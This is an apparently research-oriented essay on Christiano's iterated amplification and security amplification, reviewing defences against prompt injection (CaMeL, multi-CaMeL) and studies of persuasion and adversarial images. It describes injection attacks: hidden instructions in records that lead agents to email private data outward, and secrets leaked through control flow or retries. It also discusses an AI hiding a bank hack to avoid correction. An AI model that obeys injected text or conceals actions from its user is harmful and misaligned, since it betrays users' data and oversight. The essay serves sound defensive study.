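Christiano found it hard to imagine a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that it would count as an attack, because someone who approves of their reasoning at every level seems to have been convinced for reasons they endorse. But approval at every level shows only that a person's standards are consistent, not that they are right. A gambler who believes that a win is due after ten losses will place the bet, and will also approve of a record that reads "I bet because a win was due". Another node might ask how earlier spins of a roulette wheel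 could affect the next one, but that helps only if the copies can see why the question matters. If they all share the gambler's view of chance, they will apply the same faulty standard when they examine the evaluation.

### An intuition that has no parts

A person can sometimes answer a question within twenty seconds without knowing how they reached the answer. Meta-execution can break up the reasoning around such a judgement, but one node still has to see the whole question. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could construct a problem whose most important step depends on that question.

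The tree can ask many copies random variations of the question, which protects against flaws that depend on the exact wording. Nodes can also examine the question's meaning abstractly for signs that intuition will be unreliable, and compare the answer with answers to similar questions.

Another precaution is to treat the reaction as evidence instead of proof. Suppose a thought experiment convinces a node that some action is extraordinarily important. If the action had a 1% probability of being that important beforehand, and the reaction is 20 times as likely when it is as when it isn't, the probability rises only to about 17%. The reaction is even weaker evidence if an attacker chose the thought experiment, because an attacker would look for one that produces the reaction whether or not the action matters.

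These precautions fail if the intuition itself is wrong and every variation triggers it. Christiano argues that if an intuition passes every test, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could call it a weakness. This reply has the same gap as his answer about arguments, since the tests use the person's other intuitions as their standard.

### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano called his discussion of these cases vague, but the claims behind them can be tested with people as the nodes. Experimenters could compare people who judge arguments through pointers with people who read them in full. They could also pick a simple idea and test whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary writes the input. Christiano had tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which left him more optimistic about these claims but unsure whether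 the method was a practical way to automate programming. He gave no measurements of security and expected that, even if meta-execution works, it would be hard to tell whether it improves security.

He later added a note to the proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible. But he also wrote, without giving a reason, that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

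One possible reason is that some skills are lost when a task is split up, such as Dai's example of a translator's feel for a whole sentence. Another is that the nodes can divide a task badly. One reader compared meta-execution to programming, where a mistake in breaking up a task can cause a failure even if every part works. An attacker could look for such mistakes without corrupting any nodes.

### Training a new model after each round

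One round of meta-execution might replace a node with a group that makes 1,000 calls. A second round replaces every node in that group with another group, so each question takes a million calls, and after a third round it takes a billion. Distillation stops this exponential growth by replacing the group with a single fast model before the next round. Each question then takes the group 1,000 calls, however many rounds came before. If each round of training takes 100,000 examples, three rounds use 300 million calls, fewer than the billion that a single answer would take without distillation.

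The models don't have to become more capable during this process, as long as each one inherits fewer of the person's weaknesses than the last.

The cycle doesn't remove weaknesses that come from training itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes how KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it. Training that opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the same attack worked on two other Go programs.

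FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation in iterated amplification as medium, compared with high for training a system directly on a learned measure of human approval. A node has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail, so the process tends to avoid attacks. But a node also knows its own weaknesses well, so a corrupted node would be unusually good at attacking its copies.

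Distillation also depends on someone supervising the model during training. Christiano warns that security amplification can't replace this supervision or protect the overseer from the model in training, because the cycle needs each training step to succeed first. Later rounds produce kinds of sub-question that developers couldn't have sampled earlier, so a model's test results on current questions are weak evidence of how it will handle later ones. Christiano called this problem "pretty hard".

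### How easily current models obey hidden instructions

In prompt injection, the best-studied attack on language models, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that was only supposed to read the text follows them. The strongest models of 2026 resist nearly all standard attacks of this kind. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 25% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never succeeded against GPT-5.5.

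GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable. The 949 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and an attacker can try more than once. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large exercise in which attackers adapted their methods to each target and succeeded against every leading model they tried. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

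### A working system with unread text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". CaMeL uses the idea of unread text to protect AI agents that handle documents and take actions such as sending email. It limits what a fooled model can do rather than trying to make the model harder to fool.

It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in April 2023. In that pattern, a planning model reads the user's request but never untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools.

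Suppose a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the applicants' records, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends Julie the result. The program refers to the records by a variable name, much as a node refers to unread text as [x]. One record might contain an instruction to email the data to an outsider. This could lead the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, but that model can't send email, and the program has no step that emails an outsider. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can enforce rules, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

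CaMeL guarantees that the system's actions stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. Meta-execution offers no guarantee as strong, because its nodes can open any pointer they see.

Willison also discusses a simpler design called map-reduce, in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and can reply only whether the file is relevant. A hijacked sub-agent can get its file wrongly included or left out, but it can't send instructions to the rest of the system.

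CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write code for data it can't see, so developers must first document the exact format that every tool returns. Even then, the model can't change its plan after discovering something unexpected.

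Enforcing rules about data interferes more with ordinary work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on a set of banking tasks. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the system completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the rules off. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, attribute many of CaMeL's failures to the fact that it treats all untrusted input as equally risky. They propose light checks for reading a calendar and strict ones for irreversible actions, such as bank transfers.

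### How the guarantee fails in a tree

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when agents delegate to each other, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with the job-applicant request and three agents. A coordinator asked a database agent for the records, had its own quarantined model summarise them, and then asked a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

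The planning models of the first two agents never saw the instruction, so their plans didn't change. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outsider to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source has this flaw.

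An HCH tree has the same flaw if a parent copies text from its input into a sub-question, because the child can't tell which words the parent wrote itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes a solution called multi-CaMeL, which closely resembles meta-execution's pointers. The parent writes an instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient" and passes the content separately as a variable. The child's planning model never reads the variable, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains untrusted text.

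Averaged over the five models, the 949 attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the flaw, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and didn't specifically target messages between agents. Multi-CaMeL lowered success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

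### What CaMeL leaves open

A planning model can recreate the danger by writing too general a program. One banking task in the tests by Garby and colleagues told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. In two trials with the rules switched off, the planning model wrote a program that could use whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded. The equivalent in meta-execution would be a node that opens every pointer it receives and obeys the contents.

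CaMeL can also leak secrets through what a program doesn't do. Suppose a marker starts as "yes", and a program changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low, then later sends an email if the marker is still "yes". When the balance is high, the program doesn't change the marker, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret. The email then reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also describe how an attacker could use CaMeL's automatic retries to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Tallam and Miller add that a program's timing, or the number of times it repeats a step, can reveal information.

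Garby and colleagues built their own system to close the leaks caused by incomplete tracking, with machine-checked proofs that its tracking is sound. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In about two thirds of the 144 task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it.

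Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to pay the bill in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking where the text came from can't solve this, because the user did ask the agent to act on the file. The system could refuse to act on any untrusted file, but then it couldn't do the task, so someone has to judge whether the request in the file is genuine.

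CaMeL doesn't check the text it finally shows the user either. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat a hidden instruction from the original document, and the user may follow it. This matters more for an HCH tree than for an email agent, because the tree's main product is advice. A quarantined model that misjudges an argument can't send emails, but its wrong judgement can still become the answer. CaMeL also lets that model read the whole document at once, whereas meta-execution splits the input into pieces that are meant to be too small to corrupt the node that reads them.

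## Whether simple questions can be shown to be safe

Cutting an input into pieces helps only if the pieces are too simple to corrupt the people who read them. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* turns this hope into an explicit argument that compares two levels of complexity. The floor, k⁰, is the level at which the tree stops splitting questions and a person simply answers them. The other level, kᴬ, is the complexity of the simplest attack on a single person. The argument has three premises:

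1. The tree can split any question more complex than k⁰ into strictly simpler questions.
2. The simplest attack on a person is more complex than the floor (kᴬ > k⁰), so every question at the floor is safe.
3. A group whose members are all corrigible is itself corrigible.

Suppose an attacker finds an input of complexity kᴬ, the minimum needed to corrupt one person. A group splits the input into pieces simpler than kᴬ, so no member reads anything that can corrupt them. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than kᴬ. Christiano then repeats the step with groups of groups, until any remaining attack is too complex to arise in practice.

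The original induction required people to be benign on every input, while this argument requires it only on simple inputs, of which there are finitely many. In the discussion of Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, one commenter adds that researchers could spend a long time working out how to handle this limited set of questions and then train people accordingly, which nobody could do for every possible input.

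The third premise is a separate problem, because well-meaning people can still produce a harmful result together. The first two can fail if the floor is too high. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists this among the obstacles that might defeat his whole approach. Some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely and also impossible to split safely, in which case k⁰ would be above kᴬ.

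### Measuring how simple a question is

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning person is to come up with it at random. The person first picks a way of choosing questions that isn't actively harmful, then uses it. They might type random characters, ask about an event in their own life, or repeatedly divide the space of possible questions and flip a coin to decide which part to explore. Half the time, they draw a first question by this same process, imagine the tree answering it, and pick one of the sub-questions that come up.

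If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the question's complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base two. A question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit makes a question half as likely. Three words picked at random from a list of a thousand form one of a billion equally likely phrases, so each phrase has a complexity of about 30 bits.

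Because µ leaves out harmful strategies, an attacker can easily write a very complex question, such as a threat. The argument doesn't depend on attacks being hard to write, as long as the tree breaks up everything complex before a person reads it.

### Why a part is usually simpler than the whole

When the tree splits a sub-question Q′ off from a question Q, the first premise requires k(Q′) to be smaller than k(Q). The strategy of drawing sub-questions makes this likely. Call the questions that can lead to Q′ its parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that every question has N sub-questions. The process can reach Q′ by deciding to draw a sub-question (probability ½), drawing one of the parents (total probability Σµ(Qᵢ)), and picking Q′ from that parent's N sub-questions (probability 1/N). It can also reach Q′ in other ways, so

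µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q whenever Q accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. Christiano's example is the sub-question "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to some event. Many questions could lead to it, such as one about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so each parent is likely to account for only a small share of the total.

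If N is 16, then 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each sub-question has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. For a sub-question with M equally likely parents,

k(Q′) < k(Q) − log₂M + 5.

| Equally likely parents | What the bound guarantees about the sub-question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 5 bits more complex than its parent |
| 32 | Simpler than its parent |
| 1,024 | At least 5 bits simpler |
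| 1,048,576 | At least 15 bits simpler |

If every split removes at least five bits, a group can withstand inputs five bits more complex than any one member can. Each five bits multiplies the expected number of draws from µ by 32, so ten rounds of building groups out of groups would multiply it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The guarantee disappears if someone could guess the parent from the sub-question. Suppose an attacker writes a letter that builds an argument around an invented word. Any sub-question containing that word almost certainly came from that letter, so the letter accounts for nearly all of the probability among possible parents. The bound then allows the sub-question to be almost five bits more complex than the whole letter. Having many possible parents doesn't help if one is much more likely than the others. If there are 1,024 possible parents but one has half the total probability,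 a sub-question of that parent could still be up to four bits more complex than the parent itself.

This doesn't prove that such sub-questions are more complex, since µ may reach them by another route. Using pointers also helps, because "What does [x] mean?" could come from almost any text, whatever word [x] stands for. But some node eventually has to read the invented word. Christiano adds that if nodes behave randomly, each sub-question has more possible parents, which makes the parent harder to guess.

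He wrote of the definition itself, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use." He thought a better one would probably require the network of questions and sub-questions to be a "small set expander", meaning that every small set of questions has many links to questions outside it.

Without this property, a small cluster of questions could be closed off from the rest. An invented legal code would be such a cluster if its clauses raised questions only about other clauses and no outside question led to them. The process can draw a sub-question from this cluster only after drawing another question from it, so the sub-question strategy can't make the cluster more likely. The cluster's total probability is therefore at most the chance of inventing one of its questions from scratch. If that chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰, every question in the cluster has a complexity of at least 100 bits,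 however many times the tree splits it. Christiano called for someone to take up the analysis, but did not prove that real questions form an expanding network.

### Searching for attacks on a person

The second premise is about people, so Christiano suggests testing it by brute force. The test subject would be a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who already knows every problem others have thought of. One tester writing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten would produce two million. Christiano suspects that testers who aim for likely attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten testers would then equal 20 million to two billion random questions, so a search equivalent to 100 million looks feasible.

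If attacks have a total probability p under µ, the chance that n random questions include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 10⁸ random questions turned up no attack, the testers could be 95% confident that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. No single attack can be more likely than all attacks together, so the simplest one would have a complexity of at least

log₂(1 / (3 × 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 25 bits.

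The search would show that kᴬ is at least 25 bits, but the argument's second premise requires it to be above 30. People in Christiano's tree respond only to the billion most common questions, which serve as a core for all the tree's reasoning. If those questions are equally likely, each has a complexity of about 30 bits. If they aren't, the rarest have more.

With a gap of five bits, an attack could go undetected. If only one of the billion questions were an attack, 10⁸ random draws would miss it 90% of the time. The statistical bound would allow for 30 attacks in the core. An attacker who knew of one could try to steer the tree towards it every time. Closing the gap would take about three billion random draws.

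For a fixed list, it would be better to ask every question once. One person answering 200,000 questions a year would need 5,000 years to get through a billion. A thousand copies of a model that imitates the person, each answering one question a second, would finish in about 12 days. But someone would still have to judge the billion answers, and a model can have weaknesses that the person lacks. The list also has to exist before anyone can test it, and later rounds of amplification may add questions to it.

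The testers would also have to distinguish attacks from random failures. A person who fails at random on one question in a million would fail about 100 times in 10⁸ questions. With a model, the testers could put each question it failed to several fresh copies and see whether they fail too. A human subject remembers the first attempt, so asking again would not repeat the same test.

Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. A 30-bit core is close to the safe end of that range, which is moderately encouraging. But both figures are intuitions, since Christiano describes a search for attacks and doesn't report that anyone has run it. No random search could test the upper figure, because 10³⁰ questions would take about 30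 trillion years even at a billion a second.

### When the attacker can't choose the exact question

An incomplete search is more useful if nodes vary their wording at random, because each node then faces a distribution η of possible questions. Christiano defines the complexity of a distribution as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q. If this is k bits, no question is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under η as under µ. The chance of meeting an attack is therefore at most

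2ᵏ × p,

where p is again the total probability of attacks under µ.

If p is 3 × 10⁻⁸, a 10-bit distribution contains an attack at most 0.003% of the time and a 20-bit distribution at most 3% of the time. An attacker would need about 24 bits of influence to succeed half the time. Below that level, voting can correct the failures, so the search doesn't have to prove that the core contains no attacks if the nodes vary their questions enough.

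A single strange outcome can dominate this measure. If a node asks one particular 200-bit question once in a million times, and otherwise only simple ones, the distribution of its questions has a complexity of about 180 bits. Christiano suggests it may be more useful to ignore such rare events by using the simplest distribution within total variation distance ε of the real one. The ignored events can still cause failures, but with probability at most ε.

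### Pictures that mislead people in a hurry

Experiments on misleading people provide indirect evidence about the second premise. Some use adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a program misclassify them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures designed to fool programs would also fool people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered each picture so that ten image-recognition networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Thirty-eight people then viewed pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two labels for each one.

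The control pictures contained the same alterations turned upside down, which kept the amount of distortion but hardly affected the networks. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher when the alterations were the right way up, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In another condition neither label was right, such as when the picture showed an aeroplane and the choices were "cat" and "dog". People still picked the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

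People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that either longer viewing may make people more robust, or people may have other weaknesses that can't be found using these networks. The distinction matters for a tree that gives its nodes small tasks, because if those nodes also get only a moment to think, splitting up the input could make some mistakes more likely.

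Later studies disagree about how far people share the networks' weaknesses. In three experiments with about 390 people each, Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to compare two slightly altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit. Participants chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance after the experimenters controlled for details of the design.

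*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) bears more directly on Christiano's search, because it shows how much a search's failure to find attacks can depend on the method. People's judgements hardly changed when ordinary networks guided the search for small changes to a picture. But when the search used networks trained to resist adversarial examples, equally small changes strongly disrupted what people saw, and could push them towards a chosen category. A researcher with only the ordinary networks would have concluded that people were safe from such changes. Christiano's testers could make the same mistake if they count their two million hand-picked questions as equivalent to a billion random ones, because their methods may not find attacks as well as they assume.

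None of these pictures is simple in Christiano's sense, even though the changes are small and the viewing times short. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to make each of 10,000 pixels slightly lighter or darker, so a particular pattern of changes could have a complexity of thousands of bits. The tree is meant to split up such a picture. The experiments therefore don't contradict the second premise, but they show that an input can look harmless without being simple.

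### How far short messages can persuade

Nodes in an HCH tree mostly read text, so persuasion experiments are closer to their situation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The experimenters estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

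Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a message from GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive than one from GPT-4.5. This implies that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points, so removing the back-and-forth removed only about a third of the effect.

Shorter messages are also less persuasive, but they still change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. When AI could write freely, it averaged 294 words per message and was 4.1 points more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The experimenters then limited it to about 55 words per message, with a pause of about 92 seconds before each one. Its advantage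 disappeared, but it still moved opinions by nearly ten points. Its messages were about four fifths shorter, yet their effect fell by only about 30%.

The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference. The limits reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the study's groups, more claims went with more persuasion. This somewhat supports giving each node a single claim to judge. But before their coaching, the debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation and still moved opinions by 8.3 points, so a small number of claims isn't necessarily safe. Neither study tested people who read one claim in isolation, as meta-execution would require.

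Splitting up the claims may also move the problem to the parent. Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle why more claims persuade better, but one possibility they mention is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If twelve nodes each report that a claim supports the conclusion, their parent sees that number without reading any of the arguments. Checking each claim for accuracy would help, but people may not do it well unaided. In the 2026 study, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

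A ten-point shift in opinion is a much smaller change than a node turning against the person it serves. The participants were online volunteers, whereas Christiano has in mind careful people who know what to expect. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the shift that AI had produced had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a node answers within minutes of reading its input, so the immediate effect is what matters for a tree.

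Even the shortest of these messages are probably above the 30-bit floor. If each word were a choice between two equally likely options, a 55-word message would have 55 bits of complexity and a 200-word message would have 200. The studies also measure average effects, whereas the second premise depends on the worst question in a billion. Even if none of the more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments had corrupted anyone, this would show only that such conversations corrupt people less than about once in 30,000 times. That rate corresponds to 15 bits, and a search for attacks on the core would have to be about 30,000 times as large to reach 30 bits.

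## What the tree loses when its tasks are cut small

A person who speaks French and English can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. They rely on a feel for which phrases match, which they can use only by looking at the sentence. Wei Dai gave translation as an example of a skill that a tree loses when it cuts every task into small pieces. In the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr", "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and "mûr" can mean "mature" or "ripe". Someone who reads the whole sentence thinks of a ripe avocado, but a node that sees only "avocat" may well choose "lawyer".

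### An overseer who forgets French

Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks, so that no translator ever sees a whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the person whose copies fill such a tree an "impoverished overseer" because that person responds only to the billion most common questions.

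The plan works only if these limited people are still universal, meaning that enough copies of them could reach any level of competence. Universality is about the ability to reason, so a universal tree might know no French, but it could learn some from textbooks and human translators and store what it learned for its nodes to consult. Outside sources can also carry attacks, so Christiano doesn't claim that this removes the security problem. He hopes it separates that problem from training the agent.

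Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, supports universality by comparing progressively slower thinkers. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and that the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years, and a tree could supply that much thinking by using many copies of that person.

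But the people in this argument can read whole pages. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees are not universal, so universality has some threshold, and a person who sees only a few words at a time might fall below it.

Yudkowsky doubts that reasoning in words is enough even for people with no such limit. He thinks someone who could discuss the game of Go but never improve by playing it would lack something essential to general intelligence. Zhu answers that, for Go, a tree can search through possible moves, and a model distilled from that search can acquire the intuition that the nodes lack. The program AlphaZero learned the game in a similar way. This method works because the rules of Go define exactly which moves to search and who has won, whereas translation has no such rules.

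### Translating without reading the sentence

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano argues that a fairly simple method would probably work for translation too. The tree would first work out the sentence's meaning, then express it in the other language. To find the meaning, a node would try every way of cutting the sentence into two phrases, ask other nodes what each phrase could mean, and then ask which combinations are plausible. For "L'avocat est mûr", the tree would compare four combinations and could settle on "The avocado is ripe" without any node reading the sentence. Nodes could also ask whether a phrase is an idiom, or search a database for similar constructions.

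Dai asked how this would work on an ambiguous 20-word sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". The obvious meaning is that some of the undisciplined children were restless, but the writer might have meant that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. Christiano's method reached the obvious meaning easily. Christiano wasn't sure it could find the other one without searching a very large database or deliberately looking for meanings a writer might confuse.

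The full tree is also exponentially slow. If nodes cut each phrase in every place until only single words are left, a sentence of n words produces 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion for 20 words. Most of these are repeats, since the sentence contains only 210 distinct phrases. A distilled model that understood shorter phrases would reduce the number to 38, two for each of the 19 places to cut.

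Distillation helps only if a model can learn the intermediate skills. Dai points out that a model can learn translation from pairs of sentences, but that learning to analyse grammar and meaning explicitly may be harder. The tree would then have to learn the harder skill in order to translate. Similarly, a model might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from measurements, whereas people reasoning step by step might have to simulate quantum mechanics.

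Christiano agrees that, as a general restriction, learning all the subtasks can't be much harder than learning the task itself. To get around this, he lets the tree use patterns that fit the data even if nobody can explain them. Each such pattern then needs its own safety argument, and the more of them the tree uses, the more it resembles ordinary machine learning.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training slightly adjusts all the connections that contributed. In a tree, the mistake could have come from any of a huge number of nodes. A programmer looking for a fault in translation software can check whether each intermediate result sounds right, but Dai notes that nodes with tiny inputs can't do this.

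William Saunders, another participant in the discussion, suggested working backwards from the correct translation. Each node would ask how its inputs should have differed and pass the corrections down. Christiano would instead add the failure to a record of past experience that would inform later decisions, though he wasn't sure exactly how this should work.

### The skills that keep a tree safe

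A tree that has forgotten French can say so and recommend a translator. Dai's larger objection is that the tree would lose the skills that make it safe in the same way:

1. Understanding a request and being corrigible both depend on knowledge that people can't put into words.
2. People can use this knowledge only when they see a request and its context together.
3. If each node sees only a small piece, the tree loses the knowledge.
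4. If each node sees a large piece, an attacker can corrupt it.
5. Learning the missing knowledge from outside experts leads to the same dilemma. A long exchange could corrupt the expert, who would then teach a corrupted version, and a short one wouldn't convey enough.

Dai supports the first premise by describing what being corrigible seems to involve. The helper uses what it knows about the user and about people in general to form a picture of the user and interpret the request. It then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. Few people could write down how they do any of this. The third premise is most worrying for ambiguous requests, because someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The tree would similarly take the request too literally and wouldn't ask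 what the user meant.

The fifth premise is weaker than the others, because experts can teach before any attacker is involved. Saunders suggested that people's advance training could include an "overseer's manual" with a checklist of ways small questions can go wrong.

Dai replied that instructions precise enough to work on tiny inputs would amount to a computer program, with people serving as "human transistors". Christiano gave two reasons not to just run that program on a computer. The program might work but be exponentially slow, and amplification with distillation could produce a fast approximation of it. People answering short questions can also do much more than hand-written code. He considers the first reason more important, but as Dai observed, it applies even if the tree contains no people.

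Zhu's list of the main open problems in Christiano's research includes whether a tree can safely split every task that matters without, in effect, being an aligned AI built out of human transistors.

### An assistant that robs a bank by mistake

Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals. Dai counts this as a failure of corrigibility, and thinks such failures will be hard to avoid if the tree can't learn what people know about each other. Christiano considers it a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thinks it is much easier to prevent an AI from deliberately working against the user in this way than to prevent every possible misunderstanding.

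On this view, the tree must reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour and be competent enough that users can correct its mistakes before they build up, but it doesn't need to understand people as well as a person does. Christiano thinks that a reasonably competent agent would avoid hacking the bank, and that the situation would be recoverable even if it did. He hopes that a tree can start out poor at modelling its user and noticing ambiguity, then improve at both through amplification without ever becoming incorrigible. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection". Dai later added a note saying that the post used "corrigibility" in a different sense from Christiano's.

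The distinction answers part of the objection. If corrigibility only means not working against the user, it may need much less unspoken knowledge than Dai assumed. But the distinction is hard to apply. Saunders thought the bank hack was a failure of intent after all, because the AI had pursued a rough model of the user's morals too hard without asking any questions. His diagnosis is still fairly encouraging for the tree, because "don't push a rough model too far" is a general rule that a node could follow without knowing much about a particular user.

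Dai also argued that an AI with a poor understanding of its users would either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano's approach might then produce a useless or dangerous assistant when AI reached roughly human ability. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also expected a model's grasp of people to depend mostly on its capacity and how it used that capacity, rather than on the early rounds of amplification.

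A misunderstanding does more harm when no one can undo it. In Zhu's example, an AI helping a programmer build a web app may misunderstand many things, but the programmer can always restore an earlier version. A company founder who chooses the wrong successor may not get a second chance, and much of what makes a successor right is hard to explain.

Christiano thinks an agent can recognise such decisions without understanding all their subtleties. An agent needs little sophistication to see that an agreement binding all of one's future behaviour is a big deal and that it should consult the user. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very clever in some ways and implausibly stupid in others.

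Dai saw nothing implausible about that, since some abilities may survive splitting much better than others. The translation example supports Dai, because Christiano himself expects a tree to lose its French while becoming better at explicit reasoning. Nobody in the discussion had tested whether it would also lose the ability to recognise a dangerous decision.

### How much each node may see

Some of the disagreement comes from people picturing two different kinds of tree. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) separates them by how much information a person in the tree can take in. A high-bandwidth overseer, such as one of the one-day copies in Christiano's textbook example, has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer, such as the impoverished overseer, can respond only to a fixed,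 finite set of inputs and passes everything else along unread.

Christiano considers a set of 10⁸ possible inputs fairly safe and a set of 10³⁰ fairly unsafe. Saunders worked out how much a low-bandwidth overseer could see at each size.

| Type of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
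| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because each word is partly predictable from the others. At the same rate, a billion possible inputs would allow about 11 words, so the impoverished overseer couldn't read Dai's 20-word sentence about the children.

The set of inputs is finite, so someone could record a person's answer to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. A billion answers of 100 characters each would take up about 100 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree could accomplish a task by consulting a lookup table, however many times, should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth people could accomplish it.

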